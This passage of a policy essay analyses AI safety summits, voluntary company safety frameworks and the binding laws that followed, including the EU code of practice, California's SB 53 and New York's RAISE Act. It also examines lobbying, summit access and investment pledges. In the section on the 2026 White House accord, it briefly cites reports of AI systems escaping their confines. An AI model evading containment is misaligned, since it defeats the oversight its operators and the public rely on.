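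Smith also raises the best argument for caution, which is that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose early access to them. She cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain relative to the United States, and 11% in the EU. Yet Britain has no frontier AI law, so a country can face most of the EU's disadvantage without one. The EU's extra four percentage points may reflect the AI Act, but could equally reflect other European rules.

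Stronger proposals have come from outside the government. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments by Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and one by Lord Birt to create a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government was rejecting the single regulator. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but it had no government backing and was unlikely to get far, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

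In late November MPs were still debating the cyber bill. No British statute requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, submit a model for testing or stop when the risk is too high.

### Safety practices as an argument against rules

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make the general case for the delay hypothesis in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They argue that companies' protective technologies can also shape the law. Some help a company avoid existing rules, for example by using synthetic data to keep its work outside privacy law. Others, including model evaluations and alignment techniques, can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A safety practice may therefore be real and useful and still help a company argue that nobody needs to regulate it.

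The argument that self-regulation can delay binding law fits the summits well in one respect, because governments discussed evaluations and company frameworks there. But showing that these practices delayed a particular law would require evidence that a legislator held back because of them. California is also hard to reconcile with the argument, because legislators there used the same practices as the starting point for a law.

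The White House accord of 29 September 2026 looks more like an attempt to hold off legislation. President Trump signed it with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The external auditor goes beyond what the companies promised at Seoul. But the accord is voluntary and "morally binding" (Euronews, *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development*, 2026), which means that no court can enforce it.

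The timing is suggestive. Euronews described massive pressure on the industry after reports of AI systems escaping their confines. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced bills to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar's bill would pause advanced AI development until the department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

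Yet Trump was never likely to sign such a law. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. The accord can't have replaced legislation he would otherwise have accepted, though it may have given undecided members of Congress a reason to wait.

If the accord was meant to calm voters, it failed. Democrats won both houses of Congress five weeks later, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so the president's opposition is a much bigger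 obstacle than the accord.

### What became compulsory

The summits came too late to supply the main content of the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament had already voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023. Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing such duties with "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, as we would expect if the summits delayed binding law. The proposal failed, and negotiators agreed on binding rules in December. EU governments gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day companies accepted the Seoul commitments.

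The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with companies, campaigners and academics. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's binding duties. The code's safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models, so it is the natural European text to compare with Seoul.

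California passed SB 53 in September 2025. It has been in force since January 2026, and its strictest duties fall on large developers.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Write one, keep it current and send it to the Commission's AI Office | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year |
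| Risk assessment (I) | Before deployment; earlier "as appropriate" | Throughout the model's life, with a report to the AI Office by release | Publish a summary of the assessment when releasing a model |
| Thresholds (II) | The company sets them | The company sets them, but they must be measurable and justified | The company sets them and describes them |
| Safeguards and security (III) | Explain them | Meet stated security and safety aims | Describe them |
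| Stopping (IV) | Do not proceed if risk stays intolerable | Proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable | No separate duty to stop |
| Internal roles (VI) | Assign them | Assign them, with resources | Describe governance practices |
| Outside assessors (VIII) | Explain their role, "if at all" | Use independent ones, with exceptions | State how far third parties took part |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
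| Highest penalty | None | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same few developers as the California and New York laws.

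Incident reporting is the clearest addition to what companies promised at Seoul. British officials had recommended it in Emerging Processes, but the companies left it out of their commitments. California also protects employees who report serious dangers, which the companies did not promise to do at Seoul either.

Audit requirements are less settled. Maldonado counts audits, along with risk frameworks and reporting duties, as part of the "compliance tax" that frontier laws can impose on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But California legislators removed a yearly outside audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and the European code calls for outside evaluation of models rather than a general audit of the company.

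The promise to stop carried over least into American law. California requires a company to review its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but leaves the decision to the company. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments that brought the act into line with California's law removed the ban.

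Unlike the Seoul commitments and California's frontier law, the EU's frontier law lets a public authority overrule a company's judgement that its safeguards are good enough. The company in the earlier example, whose new model may help someone make a pathogen, could release it under the Seoul commitments once its staff decided that the safeguards were good enough. California would also allow the release, provided the company had followed its own framework and told the truth about its assessment. In the EU, the Commission could evaluate the model itself, and could restrict it or have it withdrawn if it found a serious risk.

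### Did the duties come from Seoul?

The overlap in the table does not establish that the summit texts supplied the content of the laws, because both could have drawn on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before Seoul. Stronger evidence would be an acknowledgement of the Seoul text or a feature that legislators could only have found there.

California's legislators credited the companies' practice, rather than the summit, as a source for SB 53. They wrote in the bill's opening findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The legislators also drew on a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed after he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047.

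The wording of California's SB 53 isn't evidence of Seoul's influence either. SB 53 and the Seoul text both refer to securing "unreleased" model weights, but the White House commitments of July 2023 had already done so. SB 53 also lacks the features most particular to Seoul, which are the role for a company's home government in setting thresholds and the duty to align those thresholds with international agreements.

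The EU's AI Act formally left room for the summit texts to influence its code of practice. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when it organises a code, and the Seoul commitments were an obvious example by the time drafting began. Some of the people who led the drafting had also been involved in the summits. Yoshua Bengio, who led the summits' scientific report, chaired one of the code's working groups. Marietje Schaake, who had warned at Bletchley against corporate capture, chaired another, with Markus Anderljung of GovAI as a vice-chair. All three knew the summit texts well, but they also knew the company frameworks and the research behind both, so their involvement can't show which source influenced the code.

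The better argument that the summit texts supplied the content of binding law is indirect. Frameworks had spread from three companies to 12 by March 2025, mostly around the Seoul deadline. In early 2024, when only three companies had frameworks, legislators could hardly have called them an industry practice. By September 2025 they could, and they could also tell opponents that they were asking companies for little more than what most already did. If Seoul prompted even half of the nine new frameworks, it helped make SB 53 possible, whether or not legislators had read the commitments.

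### What the companies lobbied for

Companies fought hardest against duties that went beyond their existing practice. OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2022 against automatically treating general-purpose systems as high-risk. In late 2023 the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed binding rules for foundation models, and their governments then took the same position in the negotiations.

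SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

SB 53 required less and met less resistance. Anthropic endorsed it, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and many others already did. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The second option would have let a company satisfy state law by signing a voluntary agreement. This is the most direct example here of a company using a voluntary text as the delay hypothesis describes, though the text did not come from a summit.

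The companies also split over Europe's code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

The dispute over New York's RAISE Act continued in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the act, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The large companies were not united for or against legislation, but their positions fit what the former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, that a large company may want the law to copy what it already does.

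### Is a compulsory framework still self-regulation?

In 1982, the criminologist John Braithwaite described something close to California's arrangement, which he called "enforced self-regulation". In his model, the state makes each company write rules suited to its own business and punishes it for breaking them. This lets the rules keep up with a technology that officials don't fully understand, a worry Sunak raised at Bletchley. Unlike California's arrangement, Braithwaite's model also requires a regulator to approve the rules first, so that a company can't write itself an easy set.

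A Californian developer therefore still writes the standard and sets the threshold. It may also change them, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. But it now risks a fine if it ignores its framework or misleads the public about it. xAI broke no law when it dropped its specific thresholds in August 2025. Today it would have to justify that change publicly, though a poor justification might still be lawful.

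Once a court can enforce a framework, every definite promise in it becomes a liability, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, though there is no sign that the law played a part. But any company considering a strict stopping rule now has one more reason to leave it out. To remove that incentive, a law would have to set some minimum content for frameworks, as the European code does in part.

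Fines can also be much larger in the EU than in California. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that California's strictest rules cover, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The same company might decide that a Californian fine was worth paying to release a model three months early, though it would be publicly breaking a promise.

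## What did the large AI companies gain, and what did they give up?

The summits gave the large AI companies private meetings with heads of government and praise from officials for promises that some of them had made before, but no summit text kept a rival out of the market. In return, the companies published policies that outsiders can grade and let government testers examine some of their models. Some companies gained or gave up more than others, and some of the gains would probably have come without a summit.

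### Who got into the room?

The UK government published the list of organisations it expected at Bletchley, and academic and civil society bodies outnumbered companies.

| Group on the list | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Mozilla Foundation |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | OpenAI, Meta, Hugging Face, Palantir, techUK |
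| Governments, besides the host | 27 | China, Kenya, United States |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | OECD, UNESCO |

The categories are rough, since the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati developer that later signed the Seoul commitments, counts as academia. The list included no trade unions. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, and 18 of the 34 technology companies were larger established firms, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

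Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners complained to Rishi Sunak in an open letter. The Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" about remote risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted ministers to deal with cases where people are fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode.

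The complaint was strongest for workers, who had no union there. It was weaker for civil society, since two of the letter's signatories, AI Now and Mozilla, had places at the summit. The signatories allowed for this by calling civil society's involvement "selective and limited". Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said there would be only about 100 places for ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society because he wanted a focused meeting and the venue was small (UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023)).

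The second day is better evidence of privileged access. Ten companies joined the leaders' session on testing, and the UK government's statement of the outcome listed no civil society body among the participants. According to *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), the second day of each summit was set aside for closed talks between governments and industry.

The New Delhi summit was far more open to visitors than the Paris one, with an attendance of 600,000 compared with just over 1,000, according to Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026). But ordinary visitors did not get the same access to political leaders as chief executives did. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026) lists industry leaders as speakers at the opening ceremony, alongside the French president and the UN secretary-general,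 and schedules a roundtable afterwards between industry leaders and Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Modi also planned one-to-one meetings with 35 to 40 corporate leaders, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Apar Gupta, founder of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed the programme's 793 public events in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026). He found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. No plenary gave civil society comparable access to heads of state. Gupta wrote before the summit opened, but Alanoca and Okolo reported much the same afterwards. A panel on the exclusion of civil society was held in a far-off room during the last session of the last day.

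Access doesn't prove influence, because a minister can listen to a company and then ignore it. Large companies also didn't need a summit to be heard. Sam Altman, for example, had testified to the US Senate months before Bletchley. The British summit did give companies a place beside heads of government in a joint statement about testing the companies' own products. The roundtable in New Delhi covered investment, research, supply chains and deployment, which a host government would probably discuss with these companies anyway.

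### Whose agenda was it?

IRIS's *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), a commentary from a French think tank, argues that the agenda suited big technology companies because they prefer rules on apocalyptic future risks to rules on the faults of their existing models. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described a similar problem in cyber security in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He wrote that governments once worried about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and paid less attention to ordinary software flaws that allowed data theft on an industrial scale.

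But Martin, who attended the first day at Bletchley, gives good evidence that companies were not the only ones pushing for this focus. He says Stuart Russell, an academic, made the most powerful case before the summit that AI could threaten human existence. Meta sent Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, to make the optimistic case. The guests also included the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, two non-profits that campaign about extreme risks. Governments backed a scientific report on frontier AI, which the British hosts commissioned from Yoshua Bengio, another academic, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023).

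Companies can still benefit from an agenda that others wanted, if it leaves officials less time to deal with hiring software or online fraud. But this agenda also directed attention to the leading companies' next products, which they would be unlikely to want if they were trying to avoid scrutiny.

The summits' focus on safety did not last. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted references to AI safety in the summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Word counts are a crude measure, and the Indian text does discuss "secure" and "trusted" AI. Still, if companies had captured the summits to keep governments talking about extreme risks, they had largely lost control of the summits by 2025.

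Amba Kak of AI Now thought the New Delhi summit served the industry too. She told AFP that American support for the declaration showed that its agenda was "AI-industry approved", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Critics have therefore accused two summits of serving industry, one about extreme risks and one that mostly avoided them. Both accusations could be right if companies wanted governments to leave their existing products and market power alone. Deshmukh and colleagues make a similar argument, that the summits' formal undertakings cover labour, competition and children's safety online much less. Nolan also noted that the New Delhi Declaration called for equitable AI but avoided the concentration of computing power and expertise in a few countries and corporations.

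This version of the agenda complaint is easier to defend. But governments can leave out competition because they disagree about it, and the US signature shows what the US government would accept, which may not be what every company wanted. Altman said in New Delhi that AI urgently needed regulation, according to Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’*. The journalist Karen Hao, speaking at the same summit, thought he supported only cosmetic regulation.

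Hao also warned that companies were taking control of words such as "sovereignty". Kratsios, though he spoke for a government, did something similar in his speech. Arguing for building on American systems, he said that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using "best-in-class technology". A country that took his advice could call itself sovereign while depending on a foreign supplier.

### Credit for good behaviour

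The British government gave companies credit for more than they had promised. It wrote in its summary of Bletchley that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release (UK government, 2023), which went well beyond the session's own statement. More than two years later, Singh and colleagues still described this as an agreement to state-led testing. This reputational gain did come from the summit, since without it there would have been no agreement to overstate.

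The value of the credit is harder to judge, and there is no evidence that it made the public trust the companies more. Publicity could also backfire. The best-remembered image from New Delhi shows Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei declining to hold hands on stage during a group photograph.

The credit may have helped the companies more with officials than with voters. A minister who has announced a company's promise as an achievement has a reason to keep quiet when the company breaks it. This may explain why the British technology department avoided Computer Weekly's question about missing access to models in 2024.

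### The money around New Delhi

Commercial promotion was most obvious in India. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) put infrastructure investment at over $250 billion, with about $20 billion more from venture capital firms. The largest pledges Nolan reported came from Indian conglomerates rather than the companies that build frontier models.

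| Investor | Announcement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance and Jio | $110 billion for AI and data infrastructure | Seven years |
| Adani Group | $100 billion for data centres run on renewable power | By 2035 |
| Microsoft | On pace for $50 billion across the global South | By 2030 |
| Blackstone and partners | $600 million for Neysa, an Indian AI cloud start-up | Not given |
| Google | Two $30 million funds, for government and science | Not given |

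The headline totals are easy to misread. If Reliance and Adani spent at a steady rate, together they would spend just over $50 billion in the first two years, about a quarter of Vaishnaw's figure. Microsoft's plan covers many countries and builds on $17.5 billion it had committed to India the year before.

The summit gave these companies a date and an audience for their announcements, but it probably didn't cause most of the investment. Singh and colleagues point to the 2026–27 budget, which introduced a long-term tax holiday for cloud providers using data centres in India, and to some of the lowest construction costs in the world. India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data centre capacity, so companies had a commercial reason to build there. In January, Deshmukh and colleagues had already listed Indian ventures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft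 and Amazon.

Some deals may have closed sooner because the executives were all in one city, but most of the business on display was probably already under way. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a new data centre business at Tata Consultancy Services, and Anthropic announced the opening of an office in Bengaluru. Showing that the summit caused either would require evidence that the company had changed its plans because of it. Some policymakers in Nolan's report, like the Brookings researchers, compared the event to a trade fair.

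### What the companies gave up

Publishing a safety framework takes up little of a rich company's staff time. The bigger drawback is the risk of criticism, such as Google and xAI received for late safety reports, and this risk falls mainly on companies that kept at least part of their promise.

A public limit on releases could cost a company far more, because it might stop the company from selling a model it had spent billions to build. But each company sets its own limit, and several have since loosened theirs, so the cost depends on how strictly a company wants to keep its promise.

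A company has less control over testing by state institutes than over the wording of its own policy, because it cannot choose what a government's experts find in its model. A company that grants early access also shows officials a product its competitors haven't seen and risks learning about a problem just before the launch. However, companies kept the decision on release and could benefit from expert tests they did not have to run themselves.

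The institutes' priorities have also changed. Singh and colleagues write that the institutes used to deal with bias as well, but now test for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Companies therefore face less official scrutiny of everyday discrimination, one of the harms raised in the 2023 letter.

### The bargain differed from company to company

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks before Seoul, so they had the least new work to do and stood to gain if rivals had to spend time and money on similar policies. The other 13 original signatories received the same official recognition on the day they signed. Amazon and Microsoft then wrote frameworks, but Mistral got the same recognition without writing one.

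An early framework could also be a liability, as Anthropic found when it weakened its written promise to pause. Companies that had never made such a promise could not be faulted for weakening one.

Companies that released model weights had less to gain from the Bletchley agenda than closed developers. If governments worry most about catastrophic misuse, a model that can't be recalled after release looks especially dangerous. This may be one reason Meta argued against that focus. Still, the summit included supporters of open models. Meta and Mistral took part in the leaders' session on testing, and Hugging Face and EleutherAI were on the guest list.

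The New Delhi summit suited developers of open models better. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued there that every government and hospital needs to control "the turn-on and turn-off button" for its AI. His argument also helped sell Mistral's products, because a customer can run an open model on its own machines, while the provider of a closed model can withdraw access. Chipmakers could profit from either kind of model. Larsen & Toubro, an Indian engineering company, announced a venture with Nvidia to build what it called India's largest AI factory, and AMD expanded a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services to supply up to 200 megawatts of AI computing capacity.
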